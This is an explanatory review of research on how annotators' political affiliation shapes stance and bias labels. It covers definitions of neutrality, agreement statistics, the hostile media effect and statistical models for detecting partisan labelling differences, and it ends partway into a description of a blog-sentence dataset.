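# How annotators' political affiliation affects neutrality and stance labels in political text

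## Stance labels, neutral labels and why a reader's politics might matter

Stance detection means deciding from a text whether its writer is for, against or neutral towards a named target, such as a politician, a law or a movement. Social scientists use it to compare how news outlets treat political parties, and engineers train classifiers to do it automatically. Most of this work relies on annotators, who are people (or, lately, language models) that read texts one at a time and pick a label from a short list. In a related task, bias detection, annotators decide whether a text is biased or neutral.

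Annotators' politics may influence the labels they give. An affiliation effect is a systematic difference between the labels that people of different parties or ideologies give to the same texts. A dataset with a strong affiliation effect partly reflects its annotators' mix of politics, and a classifier trained on it will reproduce that mix on new text. How large the effect can be depends on what the annotators have to decide.

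Annotators often have to infer a stance that the text doesn't state. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet that reads "The pregnant are more than walking incubators. They have rights too!" When the target is the legalisation of abortion, most readers will infer that the writer is in favour, although the tweet never mentions legalisation. If the target is the pro-life movement instead, the same tweet is labelled "against". In another example, the target is Donald Trump and the tweet calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican lineup. The writer probably opposes Trump, but a reader has to know something about the 2016 primaries to see that.

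### How a text gets its gold label

A gold label is the single answer that a dataset publishes for a text. To get one, researchers write a guideline, give each text to several annotators, check how much they agree and then combine their answers, usually by vote.

Mohammad and colleagues gave each tweet to at least eight people through CrowdFlower, a site for paid piecework. Their question had four options: the tweeter supports the target, opposes it, is neutral towards it, or gives no clue. The guideline described indirect ways of expressing a stance, such as attacking the target's rival. The researchers answered about 5% of the items themselves and hid these among the rest; anyone who matched their answers on fewer than 70% of these items could not continue. They published a label only where at least 60% of the annotators agreed, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary", and 28% of the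 tweets did not meet it. On average, 73.1% of annotators chose the majority label before this filter, and 81.85% after it.

Two of these steps could matter for politics. The hidden test items screen out careless workers, but they also screen out workers whose labels differ from the researchers' own, so any political lean in the researchers' reading would shape the pool of annotators. Dropping the contested tweets removes those on which partisans would be most likely to disagree.

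Other projects combine answers differently. Ten finance specialists labelled the tweets about company mergers in *Will-They-Won't-They* (2020), with two to six on each tweet. A majority vote settled disagreements, and the researchers discarded the 0.2% of tweets without a majority. *Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 996 Arabic tweets to three annotators and let a fourth decide when they differed. Whatever the rule, the published label leaves out the minority reading, which does little harm if minorities form at random but removes one party's reading if they come mostly from that party.

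### Three things that "neutral" can mean

"For" and "against" mean roughly the same thing across datasets, but the meaning of the remaining label varies. The tables in *A Survey of Stance Detection on Social Media* (2024) list it variously as "None", "Neutral", "Discuss" and "Unrelated". *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI news answers, treats neutrality as dependent on context, with no single definition. At least three ideas of neutrality are in use.

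A neutral label can mean that the text takes no position on the target. This covers two situations, which Mohammad and colleagues tried to separate. "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses" is evidence that the writer is neutral. Most tweets without a visible stance give no such evidence, and the researchers told annotators not to label them neutral. Annotators then chose "neutral" for fewer than 1% of the items, so the researchers merged it with "no clue" into a single label, "neither". Nearly every tweet with that label therefore comes from a writer who might have strong views that the tweet doesn't reveal. Albalawi and colleagues use a broader label, "None", which also covers tweets that are irrelevant to the target.

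"Neutral" can also mean that the wording is unbiased. For *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three researchers marked the biased words in short news passages and graded each passage by the share of its words that were biased, counting up to 10% as low bias and 10 to 30% as medium. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the two encyclopedias, defines a neutral text as one that uses even language and also presents all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion. Neither definition has much to do with stance in Mohammad's sense, because a sentence such as "Democrats say we need to put a tax on carbon emissions" reports a clear position in even language.

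Finally, "neutral" can mean that the annotator cannot tell. Some schemes record this uncertainty separately. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), which covers news about Israel and Palestine, has an "Unclear" label for texts with too little context to show the direction of bias. In *SCRum-9* (2025), a dataset of replies to rumours, "Comment" means that the reply takes no clear stance, while annotators who doubt their own answer must give a second choice and may mark that second choice "Highly Uncertain". Where a scheme has no such option, annotators who are unsure are likely to choose the neutral label.

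A clause from one of the passages in *Visual Indicators* separates the three: "Team Blue made a risky bet on abortion rights."

- What is the writer's stance on legalising abortion? Neutral. The writer is assessing an electoral gamble and leaves abortion itself alone.
- Is the wording unbiased? No. All three annotators marked "Team Blue made a risky bet" as biased, and about a quarter of the words in the full passage ended up on their list.
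- Which party does the writer favour? Hard to tell. The nickname sounds mocking, but a worried Democrat could have written the line too.

So a finding that partisans disagree about loaded words does not automatically mean they will disagree about stance labels, and a study of "neutrality" has to state exactly what it asked annotators. The boundary of the neutral category does seem to be a recurring problem. In the Arabic dataset, 66% of the stance disagreements were between "None" and one of the two sides. Annotators mostly differed over whether a tweet showed enough of a stance to count, and seldom over which side it took. If political affiliation affects labels at all, these borderline cases are where a small effect would change them.

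### What agreement measures

Researchers usually report how often their annotators agreed, but a raw percentage can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose 90% of the texts are neutral. Two annotators who each label 90% of the texts "neutral" at random, without reading them, will still agree on about 82% of them.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that the annotators produced with the disagreement they would have produced by drawing at random from the same pile of labels:

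α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if everyone always agrees, about 0 if the annotators do no better than a shuffle, and negative if they disagree more than chance predicts. Say two annotators match on 90 texts out of 100. If they use "biased" and "neutral" equally often, alpha is about 0.80. If nine in ten of their labels are "neutral", the same 90 matches give only about 0.45, since a shuffle would have matched most of those texts anyway. On ordered scales alpha can also count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. (Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa, the other common measures, make a similar correction for chance.)

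Correcting for chance agreement can greatly change how much raters appear to agree. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, four language models served as raters, and their scores for Wikipedia's texts fell within one point of each other 91% of the time. Alpha for those same scores was 0.418. Close scores do little to raise alpha when raters use only a narrow part of the scale.

Alpha has a more serious limit, which correcting for chance doesn't fix. It is calculated only from the labels, so it can only measure how much the annotators agree with one another. Trivedi, Mahor and colleagues (2026), in *You Are What You Read*, had 14 experts mark Hindi political news articles as biased or unbiased, and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which is high for a task like this. That is good evidence that those experts read the articles in the same way, but it leaves open whether 14 people drawn from the supporters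 of India's rival parties would read them that way too. Training has a similar problem, because drilling annotators hard enough in a guideline raises agreement by bringing everyone closer to the reading of whoever wrote it.

Checking whether a label is right requires evidence from outside the pool of annotators. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021) compared stance labels with users' own survey answers. Five of the researchers had assigned the labels, judging from tweets whether a user was "Pro", "Anti" or "Neutral" towards a target. This check usually isn't possible for a scraped collection of tweets or news articles, because it doesn't come with a survey of its writers.

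### Four outcomes, two of which look alike

In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) argue that some texts are ambiguous and that the disagreement this causes among annotators is a true property of the text, which they call valid disagreement. They object to the textbook view that annotators must agree before a measurement can be valid, because it assumes every text has one correct classification.

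van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, build this into a scheme of four outcomes, which frames their experiment with Dutch and American respondents. The scheme crosses two things: whether the text has a single correct label, and whether the annotators agree. Two of their test statements make it concrete.

The correct stance label for "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult" is "against immigration". If all annotators choose it, their agreement is valid. If some don't, the cause is either error (they misread the task or weren't paying attention) or bias, if the deviations correlate with something like ideology.

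"Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders" is an underspecified statement because it names an issue without taking a position on it. Some readers will see opposition to immigration and others just a report, and both readings are reasonable. Disagreement among annotators is therefore valid, and if they all agree, it is probably because they resemble one another. Van der Velden and colleagues call this annotator sample bias. The pool is one-sided, and a different pool might not reach the same consensus.

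Annotators may agree because their labels are valid or because they share the same politics. Both cases produce matching labels and a high alpha, so telling them apart requires information about the annotators or a second pool with different politics. An affiliation effect can therefore exist in principle but be undetectable in a particular dataset, because the pool included nobody who would have disagreed.

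The scheme leaves the researcher to decide whether a given text has a correct label at all, and I think a lot depends on that decision.

Whether an annotator is wrong to see hostility in the sentence about border crossings depends on the definition of stance. Under a strict definition, common in linguistics, a statement has to specify both a change and its direction, so "no stance" is the only right answer and the annotator is over-reading. A lenient definition lets annotators infer a direction from context and prior knowledge, which makes the hostile reading acceptable. Van der Velden and colleagues suggest choosing a definition by purpose. Researchers comparing the slant of news outlets need one definition and well-trained annotators, while those studying how citizens take in political news should want the spread of readings, because that is what they are trying to measure.

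### Why affiliation might shift a label

The best-documented reason to expect annotators' politics to affect their labels comes from research on news audiences. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Lebanon. Of the students, 68 called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 mixed or neutral. They rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) through 5 (fair and impartial) to 9 (strongly biased in favour of Israel). The pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and the pro-Arab students 6.7. Each side thought the coverage favoured the other, a pattern now known as the hostile media effect.

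The two groups even disagreed about what had been on the screen. Pro-Arab students recalled 42% of the references to Israel as favourable and 26% as unfavourable; for pro-Israeli students the figures were 16% and 57%. Vallone and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is that partisans perceive or remember different content, as these students did. The second is that they apply different standards, so someone convinced that the facts overwhelmingly favour one side will find a fifty-fifty account unfair, even while agreeing that it is fifty-fifty. Both seem to operate, since the gap in bias ratings remained after the researchers controlled for perceived content.

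Self-described moderates don't necessarily provide a neutral standard. The uncommitted participants' average was 3.8, closer to that of the pro-Israeli students, but Vallone and colleagues warn against using this to decide which camp was right. American opinion leaned towards Israel, so people who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way too, and the better-informed among them landed about midway between the two camps.

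This finding may not fully carry over to annotation. The students were judging half an hour of television on a subject that many of them cared about intensely. When the same researchers had Carter and Reagan supporters rate individual newspaper and magazine articles after the 1980 election, they found no general tendency to see hostile bias, and they noted that few of those participants felt strongly about either candidate. Paid annotators labeling a batch of isolated sentences may be more like those participants than like the students.

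Krismer's master's thesis, *The Hostile Media Effect* (University of Vienna, 2020), pooled 46 results from 23 studies that showed opposing partisans the same material. The groups' average ratings differed by 0.67 standard deviations (95% interval 0.42 to 0.93). An earlier meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim, with looser entry criteria, found a similar gap of about 0.62, converted from a correlation of .296. The 1985 study is a poor guide to the typical size because its effect of 2.24 is the largest in Krismer's set, and effects were smaller in more recently published studies.

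Krismer also separates two versions of the effect. In the absolute version, the two sides see bias in opposite directions, as the Stanford students did, and the average gap was 0.83. In the relative version, both sides see a slant in the same direction, but the side it hurts sees more of it, and the gap was 0.35. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. Most political statements of the kind found in stance datasets lean to one side or the other, so the relative version and its smaller gap are more relevant here.

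Two habits could produce that relative gap. One is leniency, where people take a statement they agree with for plain fact and mark it neutral. Vallone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, which had mixed results. Each side accepted the evidence that supported its view at face value and criticized the rest. Those participants were judging evidence, so applying the finding to neutrality labels is a guess, though a natural one. The other habit is contrast, where opponents of a view hear it as stronger or more slanted than it is. In *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, Gunther and Schmitt (2004) classify the hostile media effect as a contrast bias and find it puzzling because so much research shows partisans interpreting information as favouring their own side.

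For a dataset of Democratic statements, for example, leniency and contrast both predict that Democrats will choose "neutral" more often than Republicans do. The gap comes from a shift in the Democrats' labels under leniency and in the Republicans' labels under contrast. Comparing the two parties can't distinguish these explanations without a third reference point, and the Stanford moderates show how unreliable that reference point can be.

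Political knowledge should affect labels differently from affiliation. An annotator who knows where Republicans stand on immigration can infer that a Republican who says "many immigrants are crossing our borders" is expressing opposition, while one who doesn't know is more likely to mark no stance. This should happen on both sides of politics, so it isn't an affiliation effect, though it can look like one if annotators from one party are better informed. Knowledge doesn't eliminate partisanship either. Among the Stanford students, those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their own side (self-rated knowledge correlated with perceived bias against Israel at .31 in the pro-Israeli group and at −.41 in the pro-Arab group).

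| Mechanism | Where it should show | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile media effect (absolute) | Balanced coverage | Both sides mark it biased, each against itself |
| Leniency | Statements that lean one way | Supporters mark them neutral more often than outsiders do |
| Contrast | Statements that lean one way | Opponents mark them biased, or as a stronger stance, more often than outsiders do |
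| Political knowledge | Underspecified statements | Well-informed annotators mark a stance and others mark neutral, whatever their party |

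## How the link between affiliation and labels is measured

To measure an affiliation effect, researchers need to know each annotator's politics and the labels each annotator gave before a vote merged them. A dataset released with only gold labels includes neither. Even with both, the measured effect can depend on how researchers define an annotator's politics and which labels they compare.

### Recording an annotator's politics

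Studies usually measure annotators' politics by party, self-placement from left to right, agreement with a list of policies, or opinion on the topic of the text itself. In *A political spectrograph*, Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026) compared several of these measures among Americans. In the main survey, 508 people chose one of five party options, from "Strongly Democrat" to "Strongly Republican", and placed themselves on a slider from −50 (extremely liberal) to 50 (extremely conservative). They also rated their agreement with ten statements such as "The government should spend more money helping poor people", which gave each person a policy score on the same scale.

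Party and self-placement nearly coincided. Only about 3% of Republicans placed themselves left of centre, and a similar share of Democrats placed themselves right of it. The policy score matched self-placement less closely. Self-placement accounted for 61% of the variance in the policy score, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.52 and an intercept of −8. On that line, the expected policy score is about 9 for someone who identifies as very conservative (32), −8 for a self-described centrist, and about −25 for someone who identifies as very liberal (−32). A study that split annotators at the midpoint of the policy score would therefore put many centrists, and some people who call themselves conservative, in the liberal group.

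The better measure depends on why politics would affect labels. If annotators are defending their party, party is the right measure. If they mistake their own opinions for fact, their opinion on the topic matters more, and ideology can predict that opinion poorly. For example, Sabin-Miller and colleagues found that people across the political spectrum broadly agreed with the liberal position on corporate regulation and global trade.

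In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju propose asking annotators directly for their opinions on the topic. They use ten controversial topics, each with one main statement, such as "Abortion should be legal", and four opinionated statements, two on each side. Annotators first follow a written guideline to label the opinionated statements "biased", "neutral" or "I don't know". They then rate their agreement with each main statement on a five-point scale. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju hypothesize that people who agree with a statement will be more likely to call it neutral. The paper reports no results, but its design links each label to the opinion most likely to influence it.

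Another option is to measure the ideological distance between the annotator and the party in the statement. Van der Velden and colleagues asked respondents to place themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) and took the absolute difference between that score and an expert-coded position for the party. This measure ignores direction. If a party sits at 8, annotators at 6 and 10 are equally distant, though the first finds the party too right-wing and the second finds it too moderate. The researchers found no overall ideological bias with this measure or with any of three alternatives (agreement with the statement's position, a vote for the party, and left-right placement alone).

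Crowd raters can supply a political position for a text that has no party attached. When Sabin-Miller and colleagues asked people to place 68 political statements on a 100-point liberal–conservative slider, the average placements barely varied with the raters' own ideology. Individual raters were much less consistent, with a typical standard deviation of about 20 points, so a usable position requires many raters.

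Researchers also have to sort annotators into political groups. Shen and Rosé (2021), in *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, asked annotators for their ideology on a five-point scale and for how strongly they identified with each of seven American parties. They then used the answers to assign everyone to left, centre or right by hand. A libertarian who dislikes both main parties could reasonably go in more than one of these groups.

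### Comparing how often each group uses each label

The simplest method is to compare how often, in percentage terms, each political group uses each label. For *DpgMedia2019* (2019), a dataset of Dutch news articles, researchers asked annotators how partisan each article was and tabulated the answers by the annotators' political leaning. The "extreme-right" group used the partisan labels less than other groups did. This could mean that these annotators were more lenient, but the percentages would look the same if they had read milder articles.

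A chi-square test checks whether the difference in labels between affiliation groups is larger than chance would produce. It compares the number of times each group used each label with the number expected if affiliation made no difference. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) applied the test to labels that Democrats, Republicans and independents gave to social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Affiliation was related to how annotators classified a comment's subject (χ² = 22.85, p < 0.001). It was not significantly related to whether they thought the writer was vaccinated (p = 0.43) or regretted being vaccinated (p = 0.21).

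The same study also calculated kappa for each pair of parties, and the results differed from those of the chi-square test. For the subject task, where the chi-square test found an effect, the kappas were almost equal: 0.509 for Democrats and Republicans, 0.514 for Democrats and independents, and 0.505 for Republicans and independents. For regret, where the test found no effect, they ranged from 0.368 to 0.497. The two statistics can differ because kappa depends on whether people gave the same label to the same comment, while the chi-square test uses only the totals, which can match even when two groups see regret in different comments.

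Comparing totals can also miss the pattern that theories of partisan perception predict. For example, Democrats might mark 20 of 50 Democratic statements and 10 of 50 Republican ones as neutral, while Republicans do the reverse. Both groups would then have called 30 of the 100 statements neutral, so their totals would not differ. Researchers can detect the pattern by comparing the groups separately for each side's statements, which requires a record of each statement's slant.

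Another simple approach scores each annotator by how often they agree with the published label. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) used analysis of variance (a test of whether several averages differ by more than chance) to compare the average scores of conservatives, moderates and liberals, and did the same for race and gender. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a significant difference. These scores show whose views the published label leaves out. A large group has an advantage because its labels help form the majority.

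### Agreement within and between groups

Agreement statistics compare labels text by text, so they avoid the problem with totals. A small example shows why the comparison has to be between parties. Two Democrats and two Republicans label 100 texts, using "biased" and "neutral" equally often. Annotators from the same party always agree, but the parties differ on 20 texts. Alpha is 1 within each party but 0.6 between them, because the observed disagreement of 20% is two fifths of the 50% expected by chance. Pooling all four annotators gives about 0.73, and a researcher who had not recorded party might well attribute the disagreement to carelessness.

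Shen and Rosé report alpha separately for their left, right and centre groups, and *MBIC* (2021), a dataset of news sentences labelled biased or impartial, reports higher agreement among annotators with similar ideology. These figures don't show whether two groups with equal internal agreement give the same labels.

The measured agreement also depends on the version of alpha. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), a dataset of contradictory political statements, used an ordinal alpha for its five graded classes and a nominal alpha, which treats all disagreements alike, for its three unordered classes. Either version could be used for the labels "for", "neutral" and "against". An ordinal alpha counts a disagreement between "for" and "neutral" less than one between "for" and "against". This is reasonable for stance as a whole but unhelpful for studying the neutral label, because it gives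 less weight to the disagreements of interest.

#### McNemar's test on group majorities

Shen and Rosé also compared the majority answers of their annotator groups. Annotators saw two Reddit posts about the same politician, party or ideology and chose the one more likely to come from a left-leaning (or right-leaning) writer, with no neutral option. The researchers estimated each writer's politics from the forums the writer used, and they used this estimate for comparison without assuming it was correct.

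McNemar's test uses only the questions on which one group's majority matches the reference answer and the other's does not. If b is the number that only the left-leaning majority matches and c the number that only the right-leaning majority matches, the statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Suppose the two groups differ on 180 questions. If b is 110 and c is 70, the statistic is 8.9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If b and c are both 90, the statistic is zero, even though the groups still differ on 180 questions. The test only shows whether one group is closer to the reference, so researchers should also report how often the groups disagree.

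The rate at which left and right majorities differ needs a baseline, because majorities in small groups are noisy. Each pair of posts went to at most five annotators, and 43 of the 158 annotators leaned right. An average question had at most about 1.4 right-leaning answers, so the right-leaning "majority" was often one person. Left and right majorities differed on 28% of questions, but the majorities of regular news followers and of other annotators differed on 23%, so much of the left-right difference may be noise.

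#### The GRASP framework

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, put agreement within and between groups into one ratio, the group association index:

GAI = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

A value near 1 means that group membership makes little difference to agreement, however high or low overall agreement is. A value above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders, as in the example with four annotators, where the index is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, for either party. A value below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the group combines people who read the texts differently.

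The researchers tested the index on safety ratings of chatbot conversations and offensiveness ratings of social media posts. They grouped raters by race, gender, age and region, but not by politics. In the chatbot data, White raters as a whole scored 0.91, while White men scored 1.26 and White women 0.75. A single score for a political group such as Republicans could hide a similar split, for example between older and younger members.

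The index doesn't show which label a group favors, so Prabhakaran and colleagues had to go back to the label rates to explain the cohesion of White men, who chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. The index is also unstable when agreement is low. The highest value in the offensiveness data, 2.2 for raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries, came from dividing an agreement of 0.137 within the group by 0.061 with others, both very close to chance.

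Other statistics can replace alpha in both parts of the ratio. Within a group, researchers can use the share of raters who chose the group's most popular label, or negentropy, which is highest when everyone picks the same label and zero when the labels are evenly spread. Between groups, they can treat each group's most popular label for a text as its vote and calculate alpha between the two sets of votes. Of these statistics, this "voting agreement" comes closest to measuring how often the published gold label would change if one party did all the annotating.

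The researchers used a permutation test to check whether a result could be due to chance. They kept each rater's labels together, shuffled the demographic profiles among raters, recalculated the statistic, and repeated this many times. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffles produce a value at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is about 0.01. This method suits annotation data because it doesn't treat labels from the same person as independent. A chi-square test on pooled labels counts 40 labels from one person as 40 independent observations, which can make one unusual annotator look like a party trend.

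### Models with a term for each text and each annotator

Agreement statistics summarise a whole set of labels, whereas a mixed model predicts each label from the text, the annotator and the annotator's group. The model can therefore separate the effects of a slanted text from those of a strict annotator.

Van der Velden and colleagues used a linear probability model, in which the outcome is 1 or 0 (for instance, whether the respondent identified the stance correctly). In that example, a coefficient of 0.01 on ideological distance would mean that each extra point of distance raises the probability of a correct answer by one percentage point. The coefficients are easy to read, but scoring answers only as right or wrong hides which wrong label people chose.

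An ordinal model keeps all three labels. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, collected eight judgements on each of 2,050 opinions taken from news articles. Annotators said whether each one agreed with the statement "Climate change/global warming is a serious concern", disagreed with it or was neutral, where neutral meant that the writer's position was unclear. The model gives every text a stance *q*, running from "disagree" to "agree", and every annotator a shift *w*, which is their general tendency towards one end. The two add up to a score:

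score = q + w

Two cutpoints, c₁ and c₂, divide the scale into three regions, and the logistic function g(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns distances from the cutpoints into probabilities:

P(disagree) = 1 − g(score − c₁)

P(neutral) = g(score − c₁) − g(score − c₂)

P(agree) = g(score − c₂)

The model is hierarchical because the stances and shifts have distributions of their own. Text stances follow a normal distribution around zero. Annotator shifts follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on the annotator's traits:

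w ~ Normal(βX, σ²)

Here X contains traits such as party, age and gender, β contains the effect of each trait, and σ² is how much annotators vary for other reasons. The coefficient on "Republican" is the affiliation effect, which is the average difference in shift between Republicans and the comparison group after adjusting for the texts they saw. Because σ² accounts for individual differences, one unusual Republican has limited influence on the party estimate. Luo and colleagues found a slight effect, with Republicans about 1.05 times as likely as others to answer "agree".

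#### A worked example

The example in the table is a text at 0, midway between cutpoints at −1 and 1. The table shows how an annotator with no shift will label the text, what changes with a shift of 0.2, and what changes if the shift is zero but the cutpoints move to −0.7 and 0.7.

| Text at 0 | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift, cutpoints −1 and 1 | 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.269 |
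| Shift of 0.2, cutpoints −1 and 1 | 0.231 | 0.458 | 0.310 |
| No shift, cutpoints −0.7 and 0.7 | 0.332 | 0.336 | 0.332 |

The shift moves about four percentage points from "disagree" to "agree" and leaves "neutral" almost unchanged at 46%. Placing the cutpoints closer together reduces "neutral" to 34% and increases "agree" and "disagree" equally.

Suppose one party's annotators have the narrow cutpoints and the other party's have the wide ones. The first group will call far fewer middling texts neutral, without leaning in either direction. Luo's model has one pair of cutpoints for everyone and one shift per annotator, so its estimate of the party effect would be close to zero. A researcher could conclude that affiliation doesn't matter even though it changed about one neutral label in four.

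Such groups probably exist. Hube and colleagues cite an experiment by Yano, Resnik and Smith (2010) in which conservative annotators saw more bias than moderates did at both the liberal and the conservative ends of the scale.

The solution is to estimate the cutpoints separately for each group, keeping the group's average shift in the model and adding one number per group for the width of the neutral region. The data can't determine both the average shift and two free cutpoints, because moving both cutpoints up by 0.2 has exactly the same effect as shifting every annotator in the group down by 0.2.

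A related model for hate speech, from *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), has the same limitation. It predicts the odds of one rating over the rating just below it from the comment's score, the difficulty of the question, the rater's severity and the threshold between the two ratings. Severity varies by rater, but the thresholds are the same for everyone. A rater who avoids the middle ratings in favor of both higher and lower ones is neither severe nor lenient on average, so the severity term doesn't capture this tendency.

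#### When the effect depends on the statement's slant

A single shift can also fail in a dataset with several targets. For example, a dataset might contain one statement in favour of a carbon tax and one in favour of a border wall, both at 2 on the scale from "against" to "for". Annotators might read a statement from their own side as 0.2 weaker than it is, and one from the other side as 0.2 stronger. With cutpoints at −1 and 1, Democrats would then mark the carbon tax statement neutral with probability 0.253 and Republicans with probability 0.192. For the border wall statement, the two probabilities are reversed. Each party's average shift is zero, even though both statements have a six-percentage-point partisan gap in neutral labels.

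The model needs an interaction, meaning a term that lets the effect of affiliation depend on the slant of the statement:

score = q + w − γ × party × slant

Party is 1 for Democrats and −1 for Republicans, slant is 1 for liberal statements and −1 for conservative ones, and γ is the size of the effect (0.2 in the example). The sign reverses for statements against their target, because weakening those statements moves them up the scale. This term is less necessary for the global warming dataset, because every text has the same target and a partisan lean will usually push labels in the same direction.

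Cutpoints describe how a group uses the labels, and the interaction describes how it perceives the text. Jessee (2021) makes a similar distinction in *Estimating Individuals' Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning*, which studies survey respondents who rate the ideology of political actors. Meaningful partisan differences in perception remained after correcting for how respondents used the scale. Annotation data must include statements from both sides to separate the two effects. A group whose cutpoints are closer together gives fewer neutral labels to statements from either side. A group that reads the text in a partisan way gives fewer neutral labels to its opponents' statements and more to its own side's.

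### What a correlation leaves open

Even the most complete of these models estimates only an association between party and labels. Researchers can randomly assign the statements each annotator labels but not the annotator's party, so other differences between Democrats and Republicans may produce the gap.

The obvious traits to control for are age, education, gender and political knowledge. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) found that both gender and political identity were associated with different annotations, in a set of American images and a set of Dutch texts. If the liberals in a pool are more often women, comparing liberals with conservatives will also capture some of the gender difference. Luo and colleagues fitted their model with each trait alone and then with all of them together. The estimate for Democrats moved from 0.96 to 0.98 (1 means no effect), while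 the one for Republicans stayed at about 1.05. However, if party influences which news people follow, and that news influences their labels, controlling for news habits removes part of party's effect on the labels.

Shen and Rosé checked whether ideology, news reading and familiarity with Reddit were correlated among their annotators. The variance inflation factor, which is 1 when a trait can't be predicted from the others, averaged 1.04. Differences in news reading are therefore unlikely to explain why left- and right-leaning annotators labeled text differently, but the check did not cover age or education.

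Party differences in labels can also arise because annotators saw different texts. If one party's annotators happen to receive more one-sided texts, they will use "neutral" less often even if they are no stricter. The chatbot ratings in *GRASP* avoid this problem because all 104 raters judged all 350 conversations. More commonly, each person labels a small batch; Luo's annotators saw 30 to 50 texts each. Including a term for each text in the statistical model corrects for differences between the texts, provided that annotators from both parties labelled the same ones. For texts that only Democrats saw, the correction depends on the model's assumptions.

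#### Few conservatives in the pool

Many annotator pools contain few people on the right. *Filtering Context Mitigates Scarcity and Selection Bias in Political Ideology Prediction* (2023) recruited 476 Americans through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, to judge words connected with partisan topics. Of these, 62% held Democratic views, 19% Republican and 19% moderate. About 21% of Luo's annotators were Republicans, and about 20% of *DpgMedia2019*'s leaned right.

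An uneven split makes estimates less precise. Suppose that within each party, annotators' rates of choosing "neutral" have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an assumption, but a plausible one). The standard error of the difference between the parties' averages is:

15 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 100 annotators from each party, the standard error of the difference between the parties is 2.1 points. With 160 Democrats and 40 Republicans it is 2.7, the same as for a balanced pool of 128 people. For a study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 5.9 points for the balanced pool of 200 and 7.4 for the uneven one. Giving each annotator more texts helps only a little, because precision depends mainly on the number of annotators.

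Small projects have too few annotators for a useful comparison. *Misleading through Inconsistency* recorded the politics of apparently 11 annotators, five left of centre, three moderate and three right of centre. By the same formula, a comparison of left and right could reliably detect only a gap of more than 30 points. Recording the annotators' politics was still worthwhile because it lets users see who made the labels, but finding no significant difference in such a small pool would be very weak evidence that none exists.

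Detecting an interaction takes an even larger sample. If each respondent sees only one version of a statement and the groups are equal in size, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a difference between two groups, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people. Van der Velden and colleagues recruited 2,000 people in each country, and several of their hypotheses were about interactions, such as whether ideological distance matters more for underspecified statements. They based their power calculation on a simpler regression for one sentence at a time, which they acknowledge doesn't fully match the pooled model they eventually used.

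#### Many comparisons

A study with three political groups, several labels and a dozen topics can involve dozens of significance tests. Even if there are no real effects, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result.

Prabhakaran and colleagues report results both before and after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests. All results up to and including the last one below its threshold count as significant. With 20 tests, the threshold is 0.0025 for the smallest p-value and 0.025 for the tenth smallest. In the chatbot data, 17 of the main results were significant at the 5% level before the correction, and only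 two remained significant after it.

Researchers can reduce the risk of chance findings by naming the main comparison in advance. Van der Velden's team preregistered their hypotheses and analysis for the Dutch experiment and marked later additions, such as separate analyses by topic, as exploratory. If researchers named no topic beforehand and find a partisan gap in one topic out of twelve, the gap should be tested again with new annotators before anyone relies on it.

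## Datasets in which people judged whether sentences were biased or neutral

A few datasets record both the annotators' politics and whether they judged a text to be biased. These datasets come closest to a direct test of whether annotators' politics affects what they label neutral. In most of them, "neutral" means that the wording is unbiased, not that the text takes no stance.

### How liberals, moderates and conservatives judged political blogs

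Yano, Resnik and Smith (2010), in *Shedding (a Thousand Points of) Light on Biased Language*, took 1,041 sentences from six American political blogs, three liberal and three conservative, all from 2008. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read one sentence at a time for two to four cents each. They saw neither the surrounding text nor the name of the blog. For each sentence they answered three questions:

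- How biased is it: not at all, somewhat or very?
- Is the bias very liberal, moderately liberal, moderately conservative, very conservative, or in a direction you can't identify?
- Which words give the bias away?

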